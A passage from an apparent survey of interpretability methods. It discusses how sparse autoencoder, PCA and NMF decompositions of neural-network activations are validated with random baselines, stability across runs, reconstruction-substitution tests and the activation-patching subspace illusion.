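The same procedure could work for a language model, with token positions in place of times and prompts in place of conditions. But it couldn't validate PCA components, because PCA uses only the average and covariance of the activations. The surrogates match both, so their principal components are the same as the real ones apart from sampling error. The test is useful for claims that go further, such as that activations move around a circle as a text continues. Even then, a pattern that is no stronger in the real activations than in the surrogates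 could matter to the network's computation, because the network may have produced the smoothness that explains the pattern.

### Random directions and random networks

The usual evidence for SAEs is that people or language models can describe what activates a component, but they can also do this for random directions. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2021 experiment in which Bolukbasi and colleagues collected the sentences that most strongly activated single coordinates of the last layer of BERT, an early language model, and did the same for random directions. Annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets for coordinates and 82% of the sets for random directions, but in only 14% of sets of randomly chosen sentences. The patterns were real, since sentences with similar activations tend to have something in common, but they gave no reason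 to prefer the coordinates to any other direction.

A stricter null baseline replaces the whole network with one that has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained top-k SAEs on the residual streams of Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on three random versions of each:

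- one with every weight redrawn at random, keeping the mean and variance of each trained weight matrix
- one with the same random weights but the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens at the input
- the model as it was before training.

As a further control, they ran the trained model with a new random vector for each occurrence of a token, so that even a common word had no consistent representation.

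For each SAE, a language model wrote explanations of 100 components from examples, then used only the explanation to judge whether the marked tokens in a text had activated the component. At 6.9 billion parameters, the scores for the trained and random networks overlapped, while the control with inconsistent tokens scored near chance. Explained variance was also similar for the trained and random networks. In the smallest models, however, the random versions scored lower, which fits Bricken and colleagues' finding that such scores distinguish trained from random one-layer transformers.

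A random network can give interpretable components because its input already has interpretable structure. If an activation is a sparse sum Dh, multiplying it by any matrix W gives (WD)h, which has the same sparse coefficients h but has components WD instead of D. A random layer therefore changes the direction for the token "dog" without necessarily mixing it with other directions. The nonlinear parts of a network complicate this, but in small experiments by Heap and colleagues, random MLPs made their inputs look sparser, if anything. Heap and colleagues leave open whether random transformers mainly preserve sparse structure or create it.

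The components from trained and random networks did differ in how widely each component's activity was spread over different tokens. Heap and colleagues found that this spread increased from layer to layer in the trained networks but stayed low in the random ones, because most components there responded to only one or a few tokens. So the trained networks probably did contain more abstract features, but the average interpretability score doesn't measure abstraction. Heap and colleagues claim no more than this, and they point out that an SAE on a random network may be faithfully describing the simple computation it performs.

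Random networks fail when the test is specific enough. In a 2024 study summarised by Shi and colleagues, Karvonen and colleagues measured how well SAE components could reconstruct the board position in a chess-playing transformer. The best SAEs scored 0.85 on the trained network and 0.01 on a random one. Even this test needed a further control, because the score was still 0.52 at layer 1 of the trained network, where there is little information about the board. Most of that score came from pieces that hadn't moved, and it fell to 0.01 when Karvonen and colleagues left out the squares where pieces stand at the start of the game.

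### Dictionaries with frozen parts

Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained network and made part of the SAE random instead. Most of their results are for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with dictionaries of 73,728 components. They compared fully trained SAEs with three baselines:

- **Frozen decoder:** the components are random directions that never change, and only the encoder learns.
- **Soft-frozen decoder:** the components can change, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction.
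- **Frozen encoder:** each coefficient comes from a fixed random projection of the activation, and only the thresholds and components learn.

The soft-frozen design came from an observation about ordinary training. After 5% of training, one SAE already explained 0.80 of the variance, compared with 0.86 at the end, even though most of its components were still close to their random starting directions.

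In the paper's summary, the baselines nearly match fully trained SAEs. To test interpretability, GPT-4o-mini described each component and then predicted which texts would activate it. Its accuracy was 0.87 for the baselines and 0.90 for the fully trained SAEs. In sparse probing, a classifier used the single best component to detect a labelled property of a text, and its accuracy was 0.69 for the baselines and 0.72 for the SAEs. In causal editing, the baselines scored 0.73 and the SAEs 0.72. For example, an edit might transfer coefficients from "Tokyo" to "Paris", and it succeeds if the model then places Paris in Japan but still has Parisians speaking French.

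The detailed results are less dramatic. These are for batch top-k SAEs with an average of 160 active components, averaged over three seeds:

| Dictionary | Explained variance | Probing | Editing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

No single baseline matches the fully trained SAE on both probing and editing. The frozen decoder scored 0.69 on probing but is poor at editing, and the soft-frozen decoder scored 0.73 on editing but is worse at probing. Across three layers of two models, fully trained SAEs had significantly higher explained variance in all 30 comparisons, better probing in 21 and better editing in 20. Each comparison used only three seeds, so the remaining cases are weak evidence that training made no difference.

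The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than its name suggests. Training can move each component as long as its cosine similarity with its starting direction stays at or above 0.8. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the probability of any component starting that close to a given feature is below 10⁻³¹⁵. But a component can be useful without matching a feature exactly. At the 0.8 limit, a component of length one has a part of length √(1 − 0.8²) = 0.6 at right angles to its starting direction, and training can choose which of those right-angled directions it takes. The component can therefore reach a cosine similarity of about 0.6 with almost any feature, whereas two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have one of about 0.02. Raising the minimum to 0.95 still allows a similarity of about 0.31. At that setting, the editing score was 0.68 and the probing score 0.64.

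The frozen decoder is a cleaner test because its directions are random (in the version in the table, Korznikov and colleagues drew them to match the covariance of real activations). It scored well on probing because probing and interpretability scores both depend on when a component is active, and the encoder that determines this was still trained. These scores can therefore be high even if the component directions mean nothing, so a high score doesn't show that the directions are useful for steering a model. Editing does use the directions, and the frozen decoder did much worse on it.

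Choosing the best of many components also helps the baselines. Among 73,728 components, some will correlate with almost any labelled property by chance. When the classifier could use five components instead of one, fully trained SAEs beat the best baseline by between 3% and 8%.

Shi and colleagues add two qualifications. In the other two layers that Korznikov and colleagues studied, the editing scores of trained and frozen dictionaries all cluster near 0.5, so only layer 12 is informative about editing. And in a test by Makelov and colleagues (2025), a frozen decoder did markedly worse than trained SAEs. In this test, GPT-2 small completes a sentence with the right one of two names, and the test measures whether changing a few components can reproduce the effect of changing the prompt. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the evaluations rather than a judgment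 of SAEs.

### How reliable the scores are

If scores can't separate trained SAEs from partly random ones, the SAEs may be poor, or the scores may be too crude to show the difference. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) examined six evaluations from SAEBench, the standard collection of SAE tests, and found serious problems with the scores.

He first ran each evaluation five times on the same SAE, changing only the evaluation's random seed. He used the spread to calculate how far apart two single-run scores must be before the difference is probably real. The threshold was 0.016 for automated interpretability and 0.035 for probing with one component. A gap such as 0.69 versus 0.72 could come from the evaluation alone if each score came from a single run, though Korznikov and colleagues averaged over three. Targeted probe perturbation measures whether removing the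 components most important for recognising one category, such as one profession, harms recognition of that category more than of others. It was one of the noisiest scores, with a standard deviation of 23% of its mean at one setting.

Chanin also tracked how the scores changed as SAEs trained. One of them, spurious correlation removal, starts with a deliberately biased classifier, such as one trained on data in which every doctor is a man, and measures how much of the bias disappears when the relevant components are removed. When the evaluation removed 500 components, this score and the related targeted probe perturbation score both fell, which taken literally would mean that SAEs get worse as they learn.

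The planted features of SynthSAEBench allowed a third check. Chanin built an ideal SAE for the benchmark, with 4,096 true feature directions as its components and the correct coefficients. On spurious correlation removal, this SAE ranked below 11 of 35 trained SAEs. Probing scores were more reliable and mostly rose with the true quality of the dictionary. But when the classifier could use 16 components to detect a single planted feature, nearly every SAE scored above 0.99, even though the average cosine similarity between components and true directions ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. Chanin could not check interpretability or causal editing this way, because planted features have no text to describe and no language model to edit. These are two of the three scores behind the frozen-baseline comparison, and they remain untested against known features.

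Small differences between SAEs were the hardest to measure. Chanin trained four versions of the Matryoshka SAE that differed in one setting, with three seeds each. The versions differed by more than chance on only seven of 34 scores, and four of those seven measured reconstruction. On several others, including probing with one component, a different version scored best with each seed. The average rank correlation between scores was 0.44 for very different SAEs but 0.08 for these similar ones.

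A version of the probing test with 113 data sets instead of five was the most reliable. This suggests that better evaluations are possible, but one score from one run gives little basis for saying that one SAE design is better than another.

### Do the same components return?

Comparing two runs requires a rule for deciding when they contain the same component. The usual measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. The simplest rule pairs each component with the most similar one in the other run and counts the pair as a match if their similarity is above some threshold, often 0.7. A stricter rule pairs the components one to one, choosing the pairs that maximise total similarity. In a position paper, Song and colleagues (2025) argue that interpretability research should prioritise consistency, and they propose scoring two runs by the average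 similarity of these one-to-one pairs.

The choice of rule can greatly affect the number of matches. Suppose one run has three components for slightly different uses of "dog", each with a similarity of 0.8 to a single "dog" component in the other run. The simple rule gives three matches, while the one-to-one rule gives one. The simple rule's count also depends on which run comes first.

Estimates of how stable SAEs are across seeds vary widely. Chanin reports that Paulo and Belrose (2025) found only about 30% of components were shared between SAEs trained on the same data with different seeds. But Shi and colleagues report that Leask and colleagues compared two dictionaries of 3,072 components and found matches in the second for 94% of the components in the first, using the simple rule with a threshold of 0.7. Dictionary size probably explains part of the difference, because larger dictionaries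 contain more rare components, and Peng and colleagues' theory guarantees recovery only for common ones.

Work by Gerasimov and colleagues (2026) supports this explanation. They estimated how likely each component was to reappear in an independent run. The stable components carried most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction, while the unstable ones mostly responded to rare surface features of the text and had little effect individually. As a group, though, the unstable components lay in a subspace that reappeared across runs. The runs had captured the same information but divided it among different directions, as PCA does when two eigenvalues are nearly equal.

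Curved features could have the same effect. Two SAEs could each divide GPT-2's curve of token positions into segments but cut it in different places. Few of their components would then match, even though both SAEs cover the whole curve. Here, a researcher should compare the subspaces rather than the components. But a description or steering experiment usually concerns one component, so it may not carry over to another run even if the subspace does.

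Fel and colleagues (2025) also tried to make runs agree by design. They introduced archetypal SAEs, in which each component must be a weighted average of real activations, and reported that their dictionaries were much more stable. Shi and colleagues describe a later analysis by Brzozowski and Chung (2026), who traced this stability to all the runs starting from the same dictionary and found that the archetypal constraint had no advantage when each run had its own starting point. Any study of agreement between seeds should therefore report how similar the dictionaries were before training.

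Decompositions that are more stable across runs aren't always closer to the network's computation. In Braun and colleagues' experiments, SAEs trained only to preserve the network's output learned different components with each seed, while those trained to reconstruct activations were stable. Activations have strong statistical patterns that every run can find, whether or not the network uses them.

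Changing the size of the dictionary is a harder test than changing the seed. Most components in Peng and colleagues' smaller SAEs passed it. Larger dictionaries also capture something new. Shi and colleagues note that when Leask and colleagues added the missing components to a smaller SAE, its mean squared error fell by about 10%. But larger dictionaries can also introduce divisions that aren't in the data. Makelov and colleagues showed this with artificial data that formed two round clusters in 100 dimensions. A dictionary of 1,000 randomly constructed components had a lower total of reconstruction error and sparsity penalty than the best dictionary of two components. An SAE with 1,000 components could therefore return hundreds of them when the data contain only two clusters.

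For the classical methods, the equivalent of dictionary size is the rank k, the number of components. PCA always passes this test, because its first five components are the same whether the researcher asks for five or fifty. This follows from PCA's definition, so it isn't evidence that the components are real. NMF components can change with k. In Collins and colleagues' pictures of a gymnast, the component for her whole body split when k rose from one to two. Both results were sensible descriptions of the picture, and agreement between ranks can't show which of them the classifier uses.

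Changing the data lowered agreement further in Peng and colleagues' experiments. Some of the unmatched components may be real features that are rare in one of the datasets, so counting every unmatched component as an error makes this test too strict.

### Stable artifacts

If a random network gets the same score as a trained one, the score is not evidence that the trained network learned the components. If a component disappears when the decomposition is rerun with a new seed, other dictionaries describe the activations about as well without it, so it may depend more on the seed than on the network. The component could still be real, as a rare feature might be, but the decomposition is then only weak evidence for it.

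Passing these comparisons is much weaker evidence than failing them, because passing mainly rules out chance. Repeated runs share an objective, assumptions and usually data, so they repeat any mistake that these cause. Random walks are an extreme example. In a high-dimensional space, the principal directions of two independent walks are almost perpendicular, but their components plotted against time are the same cosine waves, with the same shares of the variance. The plots therefore agree almost perfectly, even though neither walk oscillates.

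SAEs can also repeat mistakes across runs. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso started an SAE at the correct dictionary but allowed it too few active components, training moved it away from that dictionary. Running more seeds wouldn't reveal the problem if they all ended at similar mixtures of features. Similarly, if the sparsity penalty favours a "dog" component that stays off for labradors, that component should tend to reappear in every run.

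Hope, Price and colleagues (2024), in *Estimating the construct validity of Principal Components Analysis*, studied how often PCA components correspond to real variables. Psychologists use PCA to infer mental functions from test scores, so the researchers simulated 100 test scores produced by two, five or ten hidden variables, with 1,000 simulations for each combination of settings. They counted a component as valid if it correlated significantly with one hidden variable, more strongly than with any other, and no other component correlated as strongly with that variable. On average, 58% of components were valid with two hidden variables, 35% with five and 20% with ten. Averaged over all settings, 45% were valid when the hidden variables were uncorrelated and 30% when they were correlated. Neither the variance a component explained nor whether it reappeared in independent samples reliably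 predicted its validity.

An invalid component can replicate very well. When two features overlap and the first principal component lies halfway between them, a second sample will give nearly the same direction, and a larger sample will only bring the estimate closer to the halfway point.

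## Running the network on the reconstruction

Random baselines and repeated runs mostly leave out the layers that take the activations as input, but a substitution test includes them. The researcher runs the network up to the chosen layer, replaces each activation x with its reconstruction x̂, runs the remaining layers as usual, and compares the result with the original output.

### Loss recovered and KL divergence

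A language model gives a probability to every possible next token. Its loss on one token is −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Substituting reconstructions usually raises the average loss. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, describe a common way to score the damage, which compares it with the damage from a much cruder change, such as setting every activation in the layer to zero:

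loss recovered = (L_crude − L_rebuilt) / (L_crude − L_original)

A score of 1 means no damage, and 0 means that the reconstruction is as bad as the crude change. The result depends heavily on which crude change the researcher picks. Suppose a model has a loss of 3.3, which rises to 3.6 when it runs on reconstructions. With some made-up but plausible baselines, the same reconstruction gets these scores:

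| Crude change | Its loss | Loss recovered |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Set every activation to zero | 12.0 | 97% |
| Use the average activation every time | 7.0 | 92% |
| Use a simpler decomposition | 4.2 | 67% |

Zeroing the residual stream halfway through a network removes nearly everything the network has computed, so almost any reconstruction does well by comparison. The raw loss increase of 0.3 is more informative. The geometric mean of the probability given to the correct token falls by about 26%, since e^(−0.3) is 0.74. A researcher can also convert the increase into training compute. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, GPT-4 running on the reconstructions of an SAE with 16 million components predicted text about as well as a model trained with a tenth of GPT-4's training compute.

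Loss only takes account of the correct token. Suppose the original model gives three tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and the model running on reconstructions gives them 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4. If the first token is correct, the loss is the same and loss recovered is 100%, although the model has changed its mind about the other two. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the whole distributions:

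KL(P‖Q) = Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/qᵢ)

where P is the original output and Q the new one. It is zero only if they are identical, and here it is about 0.42. KL is therefore the better measure of whether the network still behaves the same, while loss measures whether it still predicts well.

### Simplified models on new inputs

Both measures are averages over some set of inputs, usually similar to those that produced the decomposition. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) tested what happens on other inputs. They trained small two-layer transformers on strings of balanced brackets, with 20 types of bracket nested up to ten deep. The models had to predict closing brackets that came at least ten positions after the matching opening bracket.

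To do this, a model has to find the most recent opening bracket that is still unmatched, which it does in its second attention layer. Each token has a query vector and a key vector, and a token attends most to the earlier tokens whose keys have the largest dot products with its query. Friedman and colleagues plotted the queries and keys along their leading directions. The plots suggested a sensible algorithm, in which the first layer computes how deeply each bracket is nested and the second looks for the latest bracket at the same depth.

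They then ran the models on simplified queries and keys. One method projected the vectors onto their top few singular vectors, which is essentially PCA. Another replaced each vector with the nearest k-means cluster centre. On strings whose pattern of opening and closing brackets had appeared in training, keeping four of the 32 dimensions gave almost 100% agreement with the original model's predictions. On new patterns, the original models were still almost perfect, but the simplified ones often disagreed with them.

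The errors suggest why. The simplified attention layer tended to pick a bracket an even number of positions away from the right one. Its leading dimensions clearly recorded whether a bracket's depth was odd or even but were less precise about the exact depth, which was enough for strings like those in training. On strings nested more deeply than any in training, the original models were right about 75% of the time. A simplified version with eight dimensions did poorly at depths 11 and 12, where the original often succeeded.

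A simplification can also make a model look better than it is. When Friedman and colleagues made each token attend only to the highest-scoring earlier token, the model behaved almost exactly like the original on every test except the one with deeper nesting, where it was slightly more accurate.

The gap also appeared in four-layer models trained to predict the next character of Java code. Simplifying one attention head at a time changed more predictions on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on new Java functions. The largest effect came from a head that seemed to help copy words from earlier in a function. With that head reduced to 16 of its 64 dimensions, the model made the same prediction as before for 75% of characters in repeated words in Java, but for as few as 61% in the other languages. Java functions with deeper nesting showed no clear gap, so not every new kind of input reveals a problem.

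We can reproduce the basic failure in two dimensions. Suppose a layer's activations are (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3), and the next layer reads only the first number. PCA finds one component, along (1, 1), and reconstructs all three activations exactly, so loss recovered is 100% and the KL divergence is zero. But PCA reconstructs a new activation of (3, 1) as (2, 2), so the next layer reads 2 instead of 3. The reconstruction was exact on the original data only because the two numbers in each activation were equal.

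Fitting PCA to more varied data would fix the problem here. Friedman and colleagues think this might help in some of their cases too, but PCA could still drop a low-variance feature that is present in the data. This happened to the hard feature in Lampinen and colleagues' networks, in a PCA test designed as a follow-up to Friedman and colleagues' work. Both studies used small models, and Friedman and colleagues simplified only one part at a time. They suspect that simplifying a whole mechanism at once could produce larger gaps.

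### Errors that matter more than their size

An SAE's reconstruction error can also change a network's predictions more than the size of the error suggests. Gurnee found in 2024 that running GPT-2 small on SAE reconstructions changed its predictions much more than moving each activation the same distance in a random direction. In the residual stream, the KL divergence was about two to four and a half times as large. He called the errors pathological because SAEs seemed to be systematically losing something important.

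Random directions are a weak comparison, though. GPT-2 small's residual stream has 768 dimensions, so if the later layers are especially sensitive to ten directions, a random error puts on average only 10/768, or 1.3%, of its squared length into those ten. Real activations vary far more in some directions than in others, and an SAE's errors probably do too.

Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, therefore repeated the test with more realistic errors. They drew pairs of random vectors with the same average and covariance as real activations, and used the difference between the vectors in each pair as the direction of the error. The resulting KL divergence was generally much closer to that of the SAE reconstructions, and in layer 6 it was nearly the same. The match varied considerably between layers, so the new baseline may not explain the whole gap.

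I think this mostly rebuts the claim that SAE errors are pathological, but it also shows that they substantially degrade the network's performance, because they lie in directions where activations normally vary. A researcher who judges a reconstruction by its squared error alone will underestimate the damage if they assume the error behaves like random noise.

Some evidence also suggests that a list of active components leaves out part of what makes an activation normal. Small changes to a real activation in GPT-2 have little effect on the output, so each real activation sits on a kind of plateau. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) describes artificial activations built from SAE components. Choosing the components to match statistical and geometric properties of real activations made the artificial ones more realistic, but they still lacked the plateaus.

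### The predictable part of the error

Engels and colleagues found that much of an SAE's error can be predicted from the activation, which would be impossible if the error were only noise. They took about 247,000 activations from each of several language models, including Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1, and fitted a linear map from the activation x to the error x − x̂. On activations not used for the fit, the map explained between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error, depending on the SAE. The squared length of the error was easier to predict, with 70% to 95% of its variance explained in most cases.

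Shrinkage alone does not explain why the SAE's error is predictable. If the SAE only made every reconstruction 10% too short, the error would be a tenth of the activation and perfectly predictable. The predicted error would also point in the same direction as the activation, with a cosine similarity near 1, but the measured similarity was about 0.5.

A more interesting explanation is that the dictionary lacks some features. A feature without a component stays in the error, and a linear map can recover it from the activation if its direction doesn't overlap much with others. This would explain why the predictable part shrank as dictionaries grew. In the middle layers of Gemma 2, however, the unpredictable part stayed about the same when the dictionary grew but the number of active components didn't. If that trend continues, larger dictionaries alone won't remove the unpredictable part.

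Engels and colleagues then trained a new SAE on each part of the error. The SAE for the unpredictable part left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the predictable part, and its components were slightly harder to interpret. This fits their view that the unpredictable part contains fewer missing features, though the difference is small. A slower, more thorough search for coefficients reduced the total unexplained variance by 3% to 5% but barely changed the unpredictable part, so a weak encoder is probably not the main cause of that part.

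When Engels and colleagues added either part of the error back to the reconstruction, the loss improved roughly in proportion to the size of that part. So the unpredictable part also affects the later layers' computation, even though it may not consist of the kind of features SAEs are designed to find.

### Dense components

*Examining Language Model Performance with Reconstructed Activations using Sparse Autoencoders* lists several reasons why models might do worse on reconstructions. The SAEs may be badly trained or allow too few active components, or the assumptions behind them may be wrong. Part of the signal may also be dense (present on most tokens), which a method that looks for rarely active components would represent poorly.

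SAEs do learn some dense components, which researchers have often treated as a defect of training. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) tested this with an SAE for layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B. They found the components active on more than 10% of tokens and removed their span from the activations. A new SAE trained on what remained learned far fewer dense components. Removing the span of an equal number of ordinary components had no such effect. The dense components therefore reflect something in the activations, not just the training procedure.

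Many dense components come in pairs that point in nearly opposite directions, because an SAE's coefficients must be non-negative. If a quantity c can be positive or negative, PCA can represent it with one component, but an SAE needs one component w with coefficient ReLU(c) and another, −w, with coefficient ReLU(−c). One of these two is active whenever c is not zero.

Sun and colleagues found plausible meanings for some dense components, such as the position of a token within its sentence or the first letter of the next token, but fewer than half of the dense components could be explained this way. They also warn that the components may span the right subspace without matching the model's own directions. When several dense features are nearly always present together, mixtures of them reconstruct the activations just as well, and sparsity does little to help choose between mixtures.

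In *Decompose Sparsely Where You Should, Absorb Densely Where You Should Not*, Deng, Jin and colleagues gave the dense part its own low-rank component. They trained a rank-24 linear bottleneck alongside an SAE for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. The bottleneck can copy up to 24 dimensions of the activation without any sparsity, so the SAE had to reconstruct only the rest. This reduced the number of dense components by up to 84% and improved the SAE's performance on sparse probing.

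The bottleneck mainly captured the top principal components and a few coordinates with unusually large values. Removing the bottleneck's subspace from the activations made the model's loss 7.5 times as large. Removing the top 24 principal components, which span a very similar subspace, made it only 2.8 times as large. Two subspaces can be close on average and still differ in a direction that matters. For instance, if a direction lies 20 degrees outside the PCA subspace, removing that subspace still leaves sin 20°, or 34%, of any signal along that direction. This may be why removing the principal components increased the loss less, but the comparison isn't enough to confirm it.

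The 7.5-fold increase in loss probably makes the model worse than guessing. Guessing evenly among Gemma's roughly 256,000 tokens gives a loss of about 12.5, and the damaged model's loss would be higher than that unless the undamaged model's loss was below 1.7, which is unlikely on ordinary text. A model that does worse than guessing must be confidently wrong, which suggests that the removal broke later computation as well as taking information away. This is good evidence that the later layers depend on this subspace, but weaker evidence about what they use it for.

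In a more specific test, on topics, a classifier identified the subject of exam questions from the activations with 98.7% accuracy. Its accuracy fell to chance when Deng and colleagues removed the low-rank part, but removing 2,048 SAE components related to the topics had almost no effect. Information can therefore be spread so widely over a sparse dictionary that it survives the removal of many relevant components. A researcher who saw only the second result might wrongly conclude that the model keeps this information somewhere else, or that it isn't important.

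### Concepts in image classifiers

Researchers have used similar tests on NMF in image classifiers. In *CRAFT* (2022), Fel, Picard and colleagues cut the images that a classifier assigns to one class into crops and factorize the crops' activations. They include misclassified images because they want to explain the classifier, not the correct labels. In one example, the classifier labelled a photograph of an astronaut on the moon "shovel", and the most influential components were for dirt and ski pants, which often appear in pictures of people shovelling snow.

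CRAFT finds which components matter by randomly reducing their coefficients, rebuilding the activation, and running the rest of the network on it. It then computes each component's total Sobol index, which is the average variance in the output from changing that component while holding the others fixed, divided by the total variance. Suppose the output is 1 when two components are both present and 0 otherwise, and each is independently present half the time. The total variance is 3/16. Changing one component gives a variance of 1/4 when the other is present and 0 when it is absent, or 1/8 on average, so each component has an index of 2/3. The indices sum to more than 1 because both include the interaction between the components.

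Researchers check such a ranking with deletion and insertion tests. In a deletion test, they remove components from the activation in order of importance and record how quickly the classifier's performance falls. In an insertion test, they start with a blank activation and add the components back. If the ranking is good, performance falls quickly in the first test and recovers quickly in the second. Fel and colleagues report that their ranking was more faithful to the model than earlier ones, which relied on gradients. They also found that CRAFT helped people predict a classifier's behaviour in two of three scenarios.

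These tests rank components that the factorization has already chosen. *Sparks of Explainability* (Fel, 2024) treats that choice as a dictionary-learning problem, which makes k-means, NMF and PCA easier to compare. With ReLU activations, every k-means solution is also an allowed NMF solution, because the cluster centres are averages of non-negative numbers. Every NMF solution is also available to an unconstrained method. For the same number of components, the lowest possible reconstruction error therefore falls or stays the same from k-means to NMF to PCA. K-means is the sparsest, with one component per activation, and NMF is a compromise between k-means and PCA.

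A reconstruction with low error can still change the network's output. Suppose a classifier chooses "train" over "bus" when 10(a₁ − a₂) is positive. The activation (1.00, 0.98) gives 0.2, so the classifier chooses "train". The reconstruction (0.98, 1.00) gives −0.2, so it chooses "bus", although the squared error is only 0.04% of the activation's squared length.

Bhusal, Rampazzi and colleagues (2025), in *FACE*, found that this happens in practice. They chose images that the classifier ResNet-34 got right every time, then ran its last layer on reconstructions. With CRAFT's factorization, accuracy for the class "train" fell to 40%. Their own method, FACE, adds the KL divergence to the NMF objective:

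½‖X − HW‖² + λ · KL(F(X) ‖ F(HW))

where F is the rest of the network, including the final step that turns its scores into probabilities, and λ sets how much the predictions count. With this extra term, accuracy stayed at 100% in every class they tested.

The KL term also limits how much the class probabilities can change. By Pinsker's inequality, the absolute differences between the old and new probabilities sum to at most √(2 · KL). If the KL divergence for an image is 0.02, for example, the sum is at most 0.2, and no single class can gain or lose more than 0.1. Squared error gives such a limit only if one also knows how strongly the later layers can amplify an error.

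FACE is an improvement for anyone who wants reconstructions that give classifier outputs similar to those of the originals. But its training objective includes agreement with the classifier, so that agreement isn't independent evidence for the components. Bhusal and colleagues show that CRAFT ranks the head as the most important component for rabbits, while FACE ranks the fur first. FACE's better agreement doesn't show that the classifier uses "fur" as a variable.

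### Why a good score cannot choose the axes

Loss recovered, KL divergence and the extra term in FACE depend only on the product HW, so they are the same for every pair of H and W with that product. If a network runs perfectly on the top two principal components of its activations, it also runs perfectly on any rotation of them. The test is therefore evidence for the subspace, for the inputs tested, but not for any particular set of axes within it.

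Non-negativity and sparsity narrow the choice of dictionary, but the substitution test doesn't narrow it further. For example, it can't distinguish between dictionaries that satisfy both constraints equally well and differ only in which of the possible directions they use for "labrador".

*Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (Deshpande, 2026) supports the same conclusion. SAEs that passed a test of average KL divergence on ordinary text did not always give better results when classifiers could use only a few components. The quality of the reconstruction also did not determine which information linear classifiers could still extract from it.

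Deletion tests depend on the choice of axes because they remove components separately, but they can give the wrong axes a better score. The earlier network computes ReLU(p) + ReLU(q), so with p = 3 and q = 2 it outputs 5. Removing p lowers the output to 2. If a researcher instead describes the layer by the sum s = p + q and the difference d = p − q, removing s leaves p = 0.5 and q = −0.5, and the output falls to 0.5. The deletion test therefore scores s higher than p, although the network applies its ReLUs to p and q.

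## Changing one component at a time

Deletion tests remove components mainly to rank them. Researchers also change single components to test claims about what a component means, and they do this in three main ways. If w is a component of length one and h is its coefficient in an activation x, the changed activation is

- x − hw for ablation
- x + (h′ − h)w for patching, where h′ is the component's coefficient on another input
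- x + αw for steering, where the researcher chooses α.

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) illustrates the differences with a tiny network. The network takes a number x, computes three hidden values (a, b, c) = (x, 0, x), and outputs 2b + c, which equals x. The output doesn't depend on a, even though a varies with the input. Changing b would change the output, but b is always zero. Only c carries the input to the output.

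Suppose the input is 5. Ablating a or b changes nothing, while ablating c turns the output from 5 to 0. Patching c from an input of 1 turns the output to 1. In steering, adding 1 to c raises the output by 1, but adding 1 to b raises it by 2. A researcher who relied on steering alone would conclude that b matters most, although b is zero for every input. Steering measures how later layers respond to a change, even one that the earlier layers never make.

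Ablation is closer to a test of use, because it starts from what the network does on a real input. It can still overstate or understate a component's importance. If a coefficient always lies between 9 and 11, setting it to zero produces an activation unlike any the network has processed, which may be enough to break the output. Researchers often substitute the average coefficient instead. Ablation can also have little effect on the output even though the network normally uses the component, because later parts of the network sometimes compensate for its absence. Makelov and colleagues cite McGrath and colleagues (2023), who found such backup behaviour in large language models. Ablation is most convincing when it is selective, as in the edit, described in the next section, to a network that plays the video game CoinRun.

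Patching avoids arbitrary values, since h′ comes from a real input. It can also test a specific claim. For example, a researcher runs a language model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in", copies part of an activation from the second run into the first, and checks whether "Paris" becomes "Rome". Copying a layer's whole activation gives the later layers a value that the layer really produces, but copying only one direction leaves the rest of the activation unchanged, and the combination may be one that no input produces.

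### The subspace illusion

Makelov and colleagues showed that such combinations can make a patch succeed for the wrong reason. Take a layer with two coordinates. The first differs between inputs, but the later layers ignore it. The second would affect the output, but it is zero on every input. Two inputs give the activations (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and a researcher patches from the first into the second along the diagonal v = (1, 1)/√2:

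1. The coefficients along v are 1/√2 and −1/√2, so they differ by √2.
2. The patch adds √2 · v = (1, 1) to the second activation.
3. The result is (−1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1).

The second coordinate is now 1, and the output changes. Patching only the first coordinate would not change the output, because the later layers ignore it. Patching only the second would not either, because it is zero in both activations, so patching both would also leave the output unchanged. Patching along the diagonal changes the output only because it turns variation in the first coordinate into a value of the second that the network never normally produces.

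In general, let d be a direction that varies but is disconnected from the output, and r a perpendicular direction that the later layers read but that is normally constant, or dormant. If the coefficient of d differs by Δ between two inputs, patching along d cos θ + r sin θ changes the coefficient of r by

Δ cos θ sin θ

This is largest at 45 degrees, where it equals Δ/2. A method that searches for the direction with the strongest effect will therefore tend to mix the two in equal parts.

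The tiny network has the same weakness. Patching from an input of 5 into an input of 1 along (1, 1, 0)/√2 changes the hidden values from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, as it would for an input of 5, but c is still 1.

A transformer's MLPs have many disconnected directions. In GPT-2 small, each MLP has 3,072 neurons and writes 768 numbers to the residual stream, so at least 2,304 of its dimensions have no effect on later computation. Makelov and colleagues looked for the illusion there, using sentences that name two people, such as Mary and John, and stop just before naming the person John gave something to. The model should complete them with "Mary". Wang and colleagues (2023) had found attention heads in layers 7 and 8 that signal whether the repeated name came first or second, and heads in later layers that use this signal to copy the other name. The MLP in layer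 8 contributed very little.

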